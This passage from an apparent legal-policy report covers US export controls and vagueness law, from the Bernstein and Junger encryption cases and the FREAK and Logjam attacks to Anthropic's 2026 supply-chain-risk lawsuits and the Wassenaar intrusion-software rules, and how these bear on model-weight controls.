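President Clinton moved export control of nonmilitary encryption from the State Department to the Commerce Department in late 1996, a few weeks before Patel's December ruling. Encryption software was no longer legally a munition, but its authors gained little freedom. Fletcher notes that Commerce denied it the exceptions available to other software, including those for publicly available programs and fundamental research. Posting encryption source code online counted as an export unless the author took precautions to keep foreigners from accessing it. Printed code remained exempt, but Commerce reserved the right to control print that a computer could easily scan, which made the legal distinction between printed and electronic code less certain.

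In August 1997 Patel struck down the new rules as well. The government appealed, and her injunction had no effect while the appeal was pending.

In May 1999 two of three appeals judges agreed with Bernstein. Judge Fletcher wrote that cryptographers use source code as economists use graphs, to express ideas precisely and let colleagues test them. The Commerce Department's rules required officials to decide on a licence within 90 days or refer it to the President, who had no deadline, and applicants who were refused could not go to court. The government argued that the First Amendment did not apply to source code because it can control a computer. Fletcher answered that computers would soon respond to spoken commands, and that this should not give the government power to license speech.

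Judge Fletcher, however, limited the holding to source code as cryptographers use it, and added that much software surely is not expressive. The dissenting judge, T.G. Nelson, thought that most people want encryption code to keep messages secret and never read the code itself. He would have let Bernstein argue that the export rules were unconstitutional as applied to his own academic work, but would not have struck them down for everyone.

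The ruling lasted less than five months. On September 30, 1999, the chief judge's order in *Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice* (Hug, 1999) withdrew the opinion so that a larger panel could rehear the case, as the government had asked. Commerce then changed its rules again before the rehearing. In March 2000 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2000), a digital rights group that supported the suit, reported that Bernstein still found the new rules ambiguous, was asking Commerce to clarify them, and wanted the case to return to the district court. A judge ended the case in 2003 because the government was not threatening to prosecute Bernstein.

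### Peter Junger's course

Peter Junger taught a course on computers and the law at Case Western Reserve University in Ohio. According to the ACLU of Ohio's case summary, *Junger v. Daley*, he worried that the rules might prevent him from admitting foreign students and might make it illegal to post his own encryption programs. In a statement for Bernstein's suit, he wrote that fear of the ITAR had led him to censor his own publications.

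When Junger asked Commerce about his textbook, officials told him that he could export a printed chapter containing encryption code, but that an electronic version would need a licence if it contained controlled software. According to the Sixth Circuit's *Junger v. Daley* (2000), he never applied for one. A district judge ruled against him in 1998, reasoning that people nearly always export encryption code for its function rather than to communicate ideas.

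The Sixth Circuit reversed that ruling in April 2000. Chief Judge Martin held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas about programming. Linux Today's *Source Code is Protected under the First Amendment* quotes his caveat that national security can sometimes outweigh that protection. The court did not decide whether the export rules were valid. It explained that it was sending the case back because Commerce had just amended them.

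### What developers did while the courts were deciding

Some authors held back, including Bernstein, who said that he could not teach Snuffle, present it at conferences or post it online without a licence. Software vendors told the National Research Council that they avoided criticising the licensing system in public because they feared that officials would hold it against them in later applications. Unlike the authors who gave evidence in the lawsuits, the vendors had no motive to stress the harm, since admitting to silence made them look timid.

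Other authors published their code in print. MIT Press published the complete source code of PGP as a book in 1995. PGP's makers printed the code of a later version in a dozen volumes totaling more than 6,000 pages, even though Commerce had warned that it might restrict print that computers could scan. Volunteers in Europe scanned and proofread the pages in 1997 to produce a legal international edition.

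Development also moved abroad. In Australia, Eric Young and Tim Hudson wrote SSLeay, which became the basis of the widely used OpenSSL library. The OpenBSD operating system project did its cryptographic work in Canada and elsewhere outside the United States, and Debian, a version of Linux, kept its encryption packages on foreign servers. American firms that wanted to sell encryption abroad sometimes hired programmers there. The rules restricted exports but not imports, so people in the United States could use the foreign code freely, but American programmers who contributed to it risked breaking the law.

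Large companies mostly sold two versions of a product, one for Americans and a weaker one for export. Under a 1992 agreement between the software industry and the government, programs with 40-bit keys could get quick approval for export. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, few enough for a group of computers to try them all. The 128-bit keys that Netscape used in its American browser have about 300 trillion trillion times as many. In 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, took eight days to break a message protected by Netscape's export version. In January 1997 Ian Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley, broke a 40-bit test message in three and a half hours.

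Unclear law explains only part of this conduct. Authors delayed or censored their publications because they could not tell what the rules covered, but software companies weakened their products to meet a clear limit. The printed books relied on an express government exemption, and the foreign projects mainly avoided a licensing system that would have been burdensome even if its rules had been clear.

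### What weak encryption cost in 2015

The export versions caused harm long after the export limits ended. Web servers had to communicate with both American browsers that used strong encryption and foreign ones that used weak encryption, so the protocol that protects web traffic included "export-grade" options. Many servers kept supporting them because removing old options can break connections and few operators remembered they were there.

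Researchers announced the FREAK attack in March 2015. An attacker who could intercept a connection altered the browser's opening message to request export-grade encryption. The server replied with a weak 512-bit key, which several major browsers accepted because of a flaw, even though they had not requested it. The attacker could then work out the private key in under eight hours, at a cost of about $100 in rented computing. Many servers used the same weak key for a long time, so one calculation could expose many connections. Scans at the time found that about a quarter of all secure web servers accepted export-grade encryption, as did more than a third of those with browser-trusted certificates. The NSA's public website was also vulnerable.

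The Logjam attack, announced two months later, exploited the export version of another method for agreeing on keys. Most vulnerable servers used the same 512-bit prime number, so after a week of preparatory calculations for that prime, attackers could break each connection in about a minute. About 8% of the million most popular websites were initially vulnerable, and the researchers estimated that preparing for a single prime would let an attacker break into connections to 7% of the million.

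Browser makers and server operators soon removed the weak options. Nobody knows how many people attackers had spied on by then, because this kind of interception leaves little trace. Programming errors in browsers and poor maintenance, which left the old options in place, contributed to the problem, but developers would have had no reason to build those options without export controls. The people put at risk in 2015 included the Americans whom the controls were meant to protect.

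### How the uncertainty ended

On January 14, 2000, the Commerce Department issued a rule that let authors post encryption source code publicly without a licence or prior review, as long as they did not charge a fee for using it in commercial products. They had to send the government a copy of the code or its web address by the time they posted it. Companies could also export strong retail products to most destinations after a single technical review. In 2021 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security dropped this notification requirement for public source code that uses standard cryptography.

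Developers responded quickly to the clearer rule. Netscape and Microsoft began to offer strong encryption worldwide in 2000, and Debian moved its encryption packages into its main archive in 2002. This suggests that the old rules had been holding developers back, although a more permissive rule would have had a similar effect even if the old ones had been clear.

Companies probably did more than the lawsuits to win the freedom to sell strong encryption. The government had made concessions to them since 1992, well before any judge ruled against it. Vendors told the National Research Council that unpredictable licensing was slowing product development, and in 1999 more than half the members of the House of Representatives sponsored a bill to relax the controls. Foreign firms were already selling strong encryption, so the controls cost American companies sales without keeping the technology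 from foreign buyers. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation also built a machine for under $250,000 that broke a 56-bit key in less than three days, which made the government's preferred key lengths hard to defend.

The lawsuits probably influenced the part of the 2000 rule on public source code, which Bernstein and Junger wanted to publish and which mattered much less to companies selling finished products. They did not force the government to give way, since Karn lost, the appeals court withdrew Bernstein's victory, and Junger won only a new hearing. But Commerce had to decide how to treat public source code while a larger appeals panel was preparing to rehear Bernstein's case. By changing the rule, it avoided the risk of a binding defeat. The change also meant that the courts gave no final answer on whether the government may require a licence to publish code.

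### Whether the argument carries over to model weights

Like the developer of an open-weight model today, someone who posted an encryption program online in 1991 could not take the release back and might have had to act before knowing how officials would classify it. The encryption cases are less useful for understanding hosted access. The disputed programs ran on their users' own machines, so no court had to decide whether letting a foreigner use a program on an American server was an export.

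The closest legal parallel is imperfect because published weights are currently outside the EAR, so nobody has to print them to avoid a licence. Printing them would also be impractical, since a model with 70 billion weights at 16 bits each would fill about 56 million pages of 5,000 characters. But Commerce denied encryption software the ordinary exception for published material in 1996, and BIS could try to do the same for weights. The government would then have to defend a licence requirement for publication, as it did against Bernstein.

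A developer challenging such a requirement would face a difficulty that Bernstein did not, because nobody writes model weights and people cannot read them as they read source code. People write source code partly for others to read, and Fletcher's opinion depended on evidence that cryptographers use it to explain their ideas.

In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) conclude that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms used to build models but not the weights. They also think a licensing system for releases could survive even if weights were speech, provided it had the procedural safeguards that the encryption rules lacked. Their account of *Bernstein* is less reliable. Fletcher ruled only on source code and left object code undecided, but they read the case as holding that object code, the closest analogy to weights, is not speech. The court withdrew its own opinion, but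 they write that the government withdrew the case.

Defenders of open models argue that publishing weights is a form of scientific communication. Researchers exchange and compare weights, and examine them with software to learn how a model represents ideas. On this view, it does not matter that people need a computer to study them. Patel's April 1996 reasoning partly supports this argument. She described even object code as a kind of language and compared code to a piano roll that only a machine can play, but she expressly left open whether low-level programming languages are always speech. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), an appeals court held that object code can be speech but allowed the government to restrict it because of what it does. A court could treat weights the same way, which would give their publishers some constitutional protection but not necessarily the right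 to publish.

Strong encryption mainly protects the people who use it, so controls that weakened it made them less safe. A highly capable open-weight model could help its users defend their systems and also help attackers break into them, so the government has a stronger safety argument for restricting it than it had for restricting encryption. The powerful software industry opposed encryption controls because it was losing foreign sales. Several of the leading AI companies sell hosted access and keep their weights private, so they have less reason to fight for the right to publish weights. Researchers and smaller developers might have to challenge restrictions in court themselves, as Bernstein did, and wait years for a ruling.

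## When US courts strike down an unclear rule

Daniel Bernstein persuaded a federal judge in 1996 that two exemptions in the munitions rules were void for vagueness. Few people have since won that argument against American export controls. Courts sometimes overturn unclear rules, but they look for particular defects and give little help to a defendant who plainly understood what the law required.

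### Fair notice and limits on enforcers

The vagueness doctrine comes from due process, the constitutional requirement that the government act fairly before taking someone's liberty or property. In *Connally v. General Construction Co.* (1926), the Supreme Court considered an Oklahoma law that made it a crime for state contractors to pay less than the "current rate" of daily wages in the "locality" of the work. Workers in the same place earned different wages, and the law did not say whether a locality was a town, a county or something larger. The Court struck the law down under the fair-notice test, because people of ordinary intelligence would have to guess at its meaning and would guess differently.

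In *Grayned v. City of Rockford* (1972), the Supreme Court added that a law must give police, judges and juries standards clear enough to prevent arbitrary enforcement. Richard Grayned had joined a demonstration outside an Illinois high school, and the city prosecuted him under an ordinance against noise that disturbed classes. The Court upheld the ordinance because a court could decide whether noise had disrupted a particular school at a particular time.

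A Chicago law against loitering failed the enforcement test in *City of Chicago v. Morales* (1999). Police could order people to move on if one of them seemed to be a gang member and the group had "no apparent purpose", and each officer decided what counted as a purpose. Police arrested more than 42,000 people under the law in three years.

In *Grayned*, the Supreme Court also warned that unclear laws lead people to "steer far wider of the unlawful zone" than they would if the boundary were marked. Calfee and Craswell's model predicts the same behaviour when penalties are heavy. But courts do not measure over-compliance, so a rule can pass both tests and still cause a lot of it.

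### When courts demand more clarity, and when less

Courts tolerate more vagueness in business regulation. In *Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), the Supreme Court upheld an Illinois village's rule requiring a licence to sell items "designed or marketed for use" with illegal drugs. A shop that sold pipes had sued before the village enforced the rule. The Court reasoned that economic rules usually cover a narrow subject and that businesses plan ahead, so they can read the law first and may be able to ask the regulator what it means. The Court also tolerates more vagueness in civil laws than in criminal ones because the consequences are usually milder.

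These reasons apply only in part to the EAR. A developer can ask BIS to classify its model, but the classification won't resolve whether the EAR covers hosted access. The consequences may also be serious, since BIS can bar a company from exporting.

A court may uphold a vague criminal law if prosecutors must prove that defendants knew their conduct was illegal, because people who honestly misread the law then have a defence. Exporters have this defence against criminal charges, which require wilfulness, but not against the EAR's civil penalties.

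Judges apply the tests more strictly to laws that restrict speech, because people may keep silent to be safe. The plaintiffs in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010) still lost their vagueness challenge. They wanted to teach the Kurdistan Workers' Party, which the United States lists as a terrorist organisation, how to use international law and petition the United Nations. A federal statute made it a crime to give such groups "training" or "expert advice or assistance". The Supreme Court held that the teaching was clearly training, and that people whose conduct a law clearly covers cannot challenge it as vague for others, even when that conduct is speech. It also rejected their free-speech claim, partly out of deference to the government's judgment of the danger.

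Broadcasters did better in *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2012). The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US broadcasting regulator, had long treated a single swear word on air as too brief to punish. In 2004 it changed this policy, then applied the change to earlier broadcasts. It also fined ABC and its affiliated stations nearly $1.24 million for showing a woman's bare buttocks for about seven seconds in 2003. The Court set aside the FCC's decisions against both companies because they had no fair notice when the programmes aired. Fox had not been fined, but the Court held that the harm to its reputation and the possible effect on its licences were enough for it to challenge the decision. The Court did not decide whether the policy itself was constitutional.

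A similar principle protects companies outside broadcasting. In *General Electric Co. v. EPA* (1995), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, accepted the Environmental Protection Agency's reading of its rules on disposing of toxic chemicals. But it cancelled a $25,000 fine because General Electric could not have worked out that reading from the text. A court may thus accept a regulator's reading of a rule and still not let it punish a company that read the rule differently.

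The Supreme Court struck down two statutes more recently. *Johnson v. United States* (2015) concerned a law that imposed a minimum of 15 years in prison on people who possessed guns illegally and had three earlier convictions for violent felonies or serious drug offences. One clause defined "violent felony" to include any crime that "presents a serious potential risk of physical injury". Judges had to imagine the ordinary version of each crime, estimate its risk, and decide whether that risk was high enough. The Court had tried to interpret the clause in four earlier cases and struck it down in the fifth.

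*Sessions v. Dimaya* (2018) struck down a similar clause that the government had used to deport a man for burglary. Although deportation is a civil penalty, the Court applied the stricter test because deportation is so severe. Justice Gorsuch, whose vote decided the case, argued that civil penalties can be worse than criminal ones and that courts should not automatically accept vaguer civil laws. A company facing an export ban could use this argument, though no other justice joined that part of his opinion.

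In *Johnson* the Court stressed that it did not generally object to laws that apply a "substantial risk" standard to someone's actual conduct. A rule covering models that pose a serious cybersecurity risk would therefore probably survive if officials applied it to the tested abilities of a real model.

### Five export prosecutions

*United States v. Edler Industries* (1978) concerned a California company that had given French aerospace firms technical help with wrapping tape to make missile parts. A jury convicted the company of exporting technical data without a licence. The company argued that the definition of technical data was broad enough to cover ordinary scientific exchange, and that its methods also had peaceful uses. The Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, reversed the conviction but upheld the rules by reading them narrowly. Under its reading, the data had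 to relate significantly and directly to an item on the Munitions List. If the information also had civilian uses, the exporter had to know or have reason to know that the recipient intended a prohibited use.

In *United States v. Hsu* (2004), Eugene Hsu and David Yang had tried to buy military encryption devices for shipment to China through Singapore. They claimed that the arms rules were too vague about which devices they covered. The Fourth Circuit disagreed, largely because an undercover customs agent had told them that the device needed an export licence, so they knew it was covered even if the category's outer limits were unclear.

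In *United States v. Pulungan* (2009), Doli Pulungan had been convicted of trying to export 100 riflescopes to Indonesia without a licence. The Munitions List covered scopes "manufactured to military specifications", and a State Department official testified that the department had decided this model qualified. The department had not published the decision or explained its basis, and the government maintained that the jury could not question it. The Seventh Circuit reversed the conviction because prosecutors had not proved that Pulungan knew he needed a licence. He had tried to hide the destination, but apparently because he wrongly believed that the United States still had an arms embargo on Indonesia.

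Judge Easterbrook strongly criticised a designation that officials had "put in a desk drawer, taken out only for use at a criminal trial". The State Department could have avoided the problem by publishing the model's name.

John Roth, an emeritus professor at the University of Tennessee, worked on a US Air Force project to control drones with plasma, an electrically charged gas. He let two graduate students, one Chinese and one Iranian, use the project's data, and he took some of it on a trip to China. In *United States v. Roth* (2011), he argued that the research was at too early a stage for its data to count as military, and that prosecutors had to prove he knew the data was on the Munitions List. The Sixth Circuit rejected both arguments. It held that prosecutors had to prove only that he knew the export was illegal. A university export officer had warned him before he left. His case is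 the closest to an AI laboratory's situation, because part of the crime was sharing information with foreign colleagues inside the United States.

In the last of the five, *United States v. Wu* (2013), Zhen Zhou Wu and Yufeng Wei argued that the Munitions List was too vague to tell a seller which parts were military. They ran a business that shipped electronic parts from Massachusetts to China, including phase shifters, which are used in radar. The First Circuit rejected their argument because the rules gave criteria, the defendants could have asked the State Department for a ruling, and there was ample evidence that they knew they were breaking the law. But the court threw out the two convictions for the phase shifters. The department had classified the parts only after the shipments, and the trial judge had told the jury to accept that classification. The court held that the jury should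 have decided for itself whether the parts met the published definition.

Under *Pulungan* and *Wu*, the government cannot use a secret classification to prove that someone knowingly broke the law, and it cannot require a jury to accept a classification that officials made after the defendant acted. Neither case prevents an agency from making a decision in private and telling the company about it before the company acts.

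Vagueness claims have mostly failed because of whom prosecutors charge, and the clarity of the rules has had little to do with it. Prosecutors need to prove wilfulness, so they choose people who lied on shipping forms or ignored warnings, and those defendants can hardly claim they had no notice. A careful company that withholds a product because it cannot interpret the rule never appears in these cases. The government's long record of wins is therefore weak evidence that honest exporters understand the rules.

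### Why companies rarely take BIS to court

Most federal agencies must give notice of new rules and consider public comments, and a company can ask a judge to overturn an agency's decision as arbitrary. The Export Control Reform Act exempts BIS's work from both the notice-and-comment process and this kind of court review. A company that disagrees with a classification or a refused licence can appeal to a senior official in the Commerce Department, but it generally cannot ask a court whether the decision was reasonable.

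Companies can still argue that BIS has clearly exceeded its statutory powers, though they rarely succeed. FedEx made this argument because BIS was holding it strictly liable for illegal goods in its customers' parcels, which FedEx said it could not realistically inspect. The D.C. Circuit ruled against FedEx in 2022, and in the same month it rejected a claim by Changji Esquel, a Chinese textile company, that BIS had no power to restrict the company's purchases over alleged forced labour. Changji Esquel had to show that BIS had violated a clear and specific legal command, and a broadly worded statute contains few of these.

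Constitutional claims also survive a broad bar on court review unless Congress clearly intended to block them, according to an article in the national security law publication Lawfare that cites *Webster v. Doe* (1988). A developer could therefore argue that a BIS rule is void for vagueness or that BIS denied it a fair procedure, but it could not challenge the rule merely because hosted access fits the definition of an export poorly.

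Suing is usually unwise for a company that needs licences, even when it has a good claim. The officials it sues will decide its next application, and even if it wins, the court may only send the question back to them. A lawsuit can also outlast a model's commercial life. In the 1990s, encryption vendors were afraid even to criticise the licensing system in public. Professors such as Bernstein and Junger could sue more freely because they had no export business to protect.

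### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

Anthropic's two lawsuits against the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, are an exception. The company had much less to lose by suing because the government had already cut it off. The cases concern government purchasing, so they do not settle any question about exports, but they show what process two courts thought an American AI company was due when officials called it a security risk.

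The Department of War had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. It wanted a contract that allowed "all lawful uses", but Anthropic refused to permit lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. On February 27, 2026, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products. The same day, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced that Anthropic was a "supply chain risk" and barred military contractors from "any commercial activity" with it. The department then formally designated the company a risk under two statutes. A court in California reviewed one designation, and the D.C. Circuit reviewed the other.

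In *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*, Judge Rita Lin of the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on August 27, 2026, finding that the government had retaliated against the company for its public criticism and denied it due process. Anthropic knew that officials disliked its contract terms, but they gave it no chance to object before barring it from federal work. It learned the factual basis for the designation only during the lawsuit.

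Lin thought an earlier exchange would have mattered. The department's four-page justification relied mainly on a fear that Anthropic could switch off or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic gave uncontested evidence that it cannot reach a model once the department has installed it, and that the department tests every new version first. The company could have cleared up the misunderstanding in a letter.

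She relied on a ruling from nine days earlier about a Chinese maker of laser sensors that the Pentagon had listed as a "Chinese military company". Judge Garcia (2026), in *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd v. United States Department of Defense*, wrote for the D.C. Circuit that the listing damaged the company's reputation and barred it from competing for some contracts. Together, these harms entitled it to see the unclassified evidence and respond before the decision became final. The government can postpone this step if it gives a specific reason for haste, such as the risk that a suspect would move its assets, but a general appeal to national security is not enough.

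Lin accepted that the government can often designate a supplier under the same statute without warning, because the matter is urgent or the target is a foreign entity without due process rights. She found neither circumstance here. The government also could not claim that secrecy had prevented notice, since it had filed its entire record in public.

The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result on September 25 in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 normally requires notice before a designation but lets an agency delay notice for an "urgent national security interest". Judge Katsas, writing for two of the three judges, held that the department had satisfied due process by notifying Anthropic promptly and then letting it contest the exclusion. The department reaffirmed its decision in June (Miller, 2026, *US DoD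 reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told*). Anthropic replied that a later decision could not make up for the lack of process at the start.

The majority also rejected the free-speech claim. It found that the department had tolerated Anthropic's advocacy for years and acted only when the company refused the contract term, according to the extract in Reason's *Anthropic's “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026). Judge Henderson dissented, arguing that the statute did not authorise the designation.

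The meaning of the category was in doubt. The 2018 act defines a supply chain risk as the risk that someone "may sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function" or otherwise manipulate a product to disrupt its use. This does not obviously cover a supplier that openly insists on contractual limits. In April, the same three judges had called the meaning of the term a novel and difficult question, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for using a dictionary to settle key parts of that meaning when Congress's own words pointed to different threats.

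Anthropic asked the full court on October 13 to rehear the case, and the request was pending in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably grant the request, because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

The cases also contain some evidence of how other companies react to an unclear order. After Hegseth's announcement, several law firms suggested that military contractors reconsider their dealings with Anthropic. Government lawyers later read the order much more narrowly, telling the California court that contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the department, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. On that reading, a contractor that had dropped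 Claude from its commercial business on its lawyers' advice would have done more than the order required, though the ruling does not establish how many did. TechNet's *Trade Associations Amicus Brief* (2026), filed on behalf of several technology industry groups, argued that the designation's ambiguity burdened companies other than Anthropic.

### How far the rulings reach beyond procurement

Both courts treated due process as a right to notice and a chance to respond, so neither ruling helps a developer that objects to the wording of an export rule.

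The rulings are more relevant to a developer that the government has singled out, but procurement bans and export restrictions have different legal starting points. A procurement ban makes a company ineligible to compete for government work, and *Hesai* treats this as the loss of a protected interest when a damaging public label comes with it. An is-informed letter, which restricts exports, may be private and carry no label. The Supreme Court also held in *Buttfield v. Stranahan* (1904) that nobody has a vested right to trade with foreign countries. However, an export letter can stop a company from serving willing customers, while a procurement ban mainly governs purchases by the government and its contractors.

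*Ralls Corp. v. CFIUS* (2014), which Garcia cites, may be a better guide because it did not involve procurement. President Obama had ordered a Chinese-owned company to give up wind farm projects near a US Navy site in Oregon. The D.C. Circuit held that the company was entitled to see the unclassified evidence and answer it. A developer ordered to shut down an existing service could argue that it is owed the same process, because the order takes away a business it already has. Its claim would be weaker if BIS refused permission to launch a new service.

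### An undefined term, a secret text and a letter to one company

Suppose BIS fined a developer because its model had answered foreigners' prompts, on the theory that each answer was an export. A challenge to the whole definition of "export" would almost certainly fail, because the word has many clear applications, such as emailing the design of a controlled machine to a buyer abroad, and courts tolerate more vagueness in economic rules. The developer would do better to contest the fine itself. If BIS had never said that it considered hosted access an export, *Fox* and *General Electric* would support a fair-notice defence. That defence would cover only past conduct, because BIS could publish its interpretation and enforce it from then on.

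A secret rule is open to challenge if officials try to punish someone who has not seen it. *Pulungan* makes such a person hard to convict, and the Freedom of Information Act bars agencies from holding people to general rules that the agencies should have published but did not, unless those people had actual notice. A company that has received the text has actual notice and must comply.

These protections do little for a competitor that hears rumours of a secret standard and holds back a model as a precaution. It may be unable to sue because nobody has punished it. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court ruled that lawyers and human rights groups could not sue over surveillance they feared but could not prove, even though they had spent money to avoid it. It reasoned that people cannot create a right to sue by spending money to avoid a harm that may never come. Courts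 hear challenges before enforcement when the challenger faces a credible threat of prosecution, as in *Humanitarian Law Project*, but a company that cannot read the rule will struggle to show such a threat.

A clearly worded is-informed letter gives its recipient better notice than any general rule. The more serious objection is that officials might choose their targets arbitrarily. Under vagueness doctrine, a court would assess this objection by examining the provision that authorises the letters, and it would probably find a sufficient standard if the provision names particular users or uses of concern. If BIS restricted one developer but not a rival with a similar model, the restricted developer could claim unequal treatment. It would have to show that the government had no rational reason for the difference, and courts are especially reluctant to find this when officials have broad discretion.

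## "Intrusion software" from 2013 to 2021: a definition that caught defenders

Courts seldom free exporters from an unclear export control, but exporters can sometimes persuade an agency to rewrite one before it takes effect. Security researchers and companies did this in 2015 with a US proposal on "intrusion software". Governments had wanted to restrict the sale of spyware, but their wording also covered the work of people who find and fix security flaws.

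### Why the control began

The Wassenaar Arrangement is an agreement among some forty states to control exports of weapons and dual-use goods on common lists. Ruohonen and Kimppa (2019) explain in *Updating the Wassenaar Debate Once Again* that each member writes and enforces its own rules and that none can veto another's exports. The same text can therefore have different effects in Britain, Japan and the United States.

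In the early 2010s, several cases came to light in which repressive governments had used commercial surveillance technology against their citizens. The Register's *Export control laws force student to censor infosec research* (2015) gives the example of FinFisher, whose makers sold it to Bahrain. Human rights groups pressed for controls, and in December 2013 the Wassenaar members expanded their control list to cover both equipment for monitoring internet traffic on a national scale and a set of tools connected with intrusion software.

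Under the definition, intrusion software is software "specially designed or modified to avoid detection by 'monitoring tools'", such as antivirus programs, or to defeat a device's "protective countermeasures", such as sandboxing, which confines a program so that it cannot reach the rest of the machine. The software must also either extract or change data, or alter "the standard execution path of a program or process" so that the device runs instructions from outside. The definition excludes debuggers and copy-protection software, among other things.

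The members controlled systems and software specially designed to generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software, and the technology required to develop intrusion software, but not intrusion software itself. A spyware company would need a licence to export the console that directs its spyware, but not to export the spyware that runs on a victim's phone.

The definition depends on what a program does to a computer, regardless of whether the owner agreed. A spy and a tester hired by the owner may use programs that do exactly the same things.

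### How the control reached security research

A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker can use, and an exploit is code that uses it. A researcher who finds a flaw in a web browser often writes a small exploit to prove the flaw is serious. If the exploit escapes the browser's sandbox and runs the researcher's instructions, it meets the definition of intrusion software.

Companies also hire penetration testers to try to break into their networks and report how they did it. The testers' software launches exploits and sends commands to them, so it is software for operating and delivering intrusion software, and exporting it would need a licence.

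Sharing a vulnerability report raised a less obvious problem, because the exploit was not on the list but an explanation of how to build it could be "technology" for developing intrusion software. Emailing that explanation to a browser company's engineers in Germany would be an export, and showing it to a foreign colleague in California would be a deemed export.

The researcher could avoid the control by publishing the explanation, since the EAR exclude published technology, but publishing would also reveal the flaw to criminals. Researchers usually report a flaw privately to the software's maker first, to give it time to fix the problem, and that private report might have needed a licence.

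Seven months before the US proposal, Bratus, Capelis and colleagues (2014) warned about the definition's effect on research in *Why Wassenaar Arrangement's Definitions of Intrusion Software and Controlled Items*. They supported the aim of protecting dissidents but proposed different wording. Ruohonen and Kimppa add that the second branch of the definition misses many attacks, because an attacker who uses an error in a program's logic may never need to make the program run outside instructions. They also point out that firewalls extract data, but this criticism is weaker because an ordinary firewall is not built to evade monitoring or defeat protections, so it would not meet the whole definition.

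### The US proposal of May 2015

BIS normally turns Wassenaar decisions straight into final rules. For intrusion software, it asked for comments first, although the law did not require it to. Wolf (2015), the Commerce Department official then in charge of export controls, told a conference that BIS did this because it lacked "a solid sense for what the collateral impacts would be".

The proposal, BIS's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015), would have required a licence for every destination except Canada, with almost none of the usual exceptions. BIS said that the controlled products "include network penetration testing products" and that the controlled technology included "proprietary research on the vulnerabilities and exploitation of computers". Officials would mostly have looked favourably on applications to export to American companies' subsidiaries and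 to business partners in allied countries. They would have judged most others case by case, taking human rights into account.

BIS would by default refuse a license for any item that had or supported "rootkit or zero-day exploit capabilities". A rootkit hides an intruder's presence on a machine, and a zero-day is a flaw the software's maker does not yet know about. Finding such flaws before criminals do is a large part of security research.

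The Federal Register's page for the proposal shows 264 comments, though BIS later put the total at almost 300. According to BIS's summary in the Federal Register (2021), many commenters thought that the entries were too broad, technically inaccurate and a burden on legitimate business, and that the control on technology could cripple research. The commenters had an interest in a lighter rule, but Wolf, who had little reason to exaggerate the faults of his own agency's draft, accepted in November 2015 that the rule's impact "would be dramatically greater than originally intended".

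### Answers that raised new questions

During the comment period, BIS published answers to common questions. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), which had supported Bernstein's suit, welcomed some of them, including BIS's confirmation that a researcher could give unpublished work to conference organisers for publication at the conference.

But EFF found that two of BIS's answers conflicted. In one, BIS told researchers they could send a software maker a working demonstration of a flaw without a licence. In the other, it wrote that "information on how to prepare the exploit for delivery" was controlled, and EFF could not see how a researcher could send a working exploit without including such information. BIS also left open whether a researcher needed a licence to report a flaw that the maker would fix but never make public, which EFF noted is how many reports end.

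Another answer concerned programs that update themselves, such as Google's Chrome browser. BIS said that an updater needed no licence because, although it might defeat a computer's protections, it did not generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software. Export Law Blog's *BIS Cybersecurity FAQs Reach the Right Result for All the Wrong Reasons* argues that some code in the browser has to deliver the updater, and that this code would fit the entry. Google could rely on the answer, but a company with a slightly different product could not tell whether BIS would apply the same reasoning to it.

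BIS had answered that information about a flaw and its causes would not be controlled, but Martin and Willis (2015), writing for Google, still thought that such information in a vulnerability report could sometimes be controlled.

### What researchers and companies did

The clearest change in behaviour happened in Japan, which had already put the control into force. Contestants at Pwn2Own win prizes for breaking into phones and browsers. Hewlett-Packard (HP) sponsored the contest through its Zero Day Initiative, which bought every flaw shown and reported it directly to the maker. *PacSec (Tokyo Nov 11-12)* (Ruiu, 2015), the organiser's announcement, reported that HP would stay out of the mobile contest in Tokyo that November because of concerns about Japan's version of the rules.

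Jewel Timpe, an HP manager, told the security news site Threatpost that the company saw no easy way to get licences quickly enough for a live contest. HP had sponsored Pwn2Own in Vancouver that spring and still expected to return, and both Timpe and Ruiu found Canada's version of the control much clearer. Since the company and the type of contest were the same, the difference between the two countries' rules probably explains much of HP's decision to stay away. Delay mattered too, because HP would also have stayed away under a clear rule if licences took weeks.

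HP reportedly spent over $1 million on legal research into the arrangement, a figure that Ruiu insisted on and Timpe would not confirm. Ruiu looked for another sponsor and planned to hold the contest anyway. HP's withdrawal fits the economic prediction that a firm will drop an activity when extra care cannot settle whether it is legal.

In 2015, Grant Willcox, a student at Northumbria University in England, published his dissertation without several exploits he had built to get past EMET, a free Microsoft tool that blocks many attacks. According to Threatpost, the university's ethics board forbade him to publish the code, and he believed he would need a licence to share it privately with researchers outside Britain. He asked the British customs authority, which referred him to another department. He thought the board might have refused even if it had been able to read BIS's answers in time.

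Willcox may have over-complied. EFF (2015) read the British rules as not controlling exploits themselves, although explaining how to develop one might still need a licence. British officials later issued guidance, but iTnews' *Infosec pros hit back over new UK software export controls* reports that it was not legally binding and that the officials advised exporters to consult lawyers.

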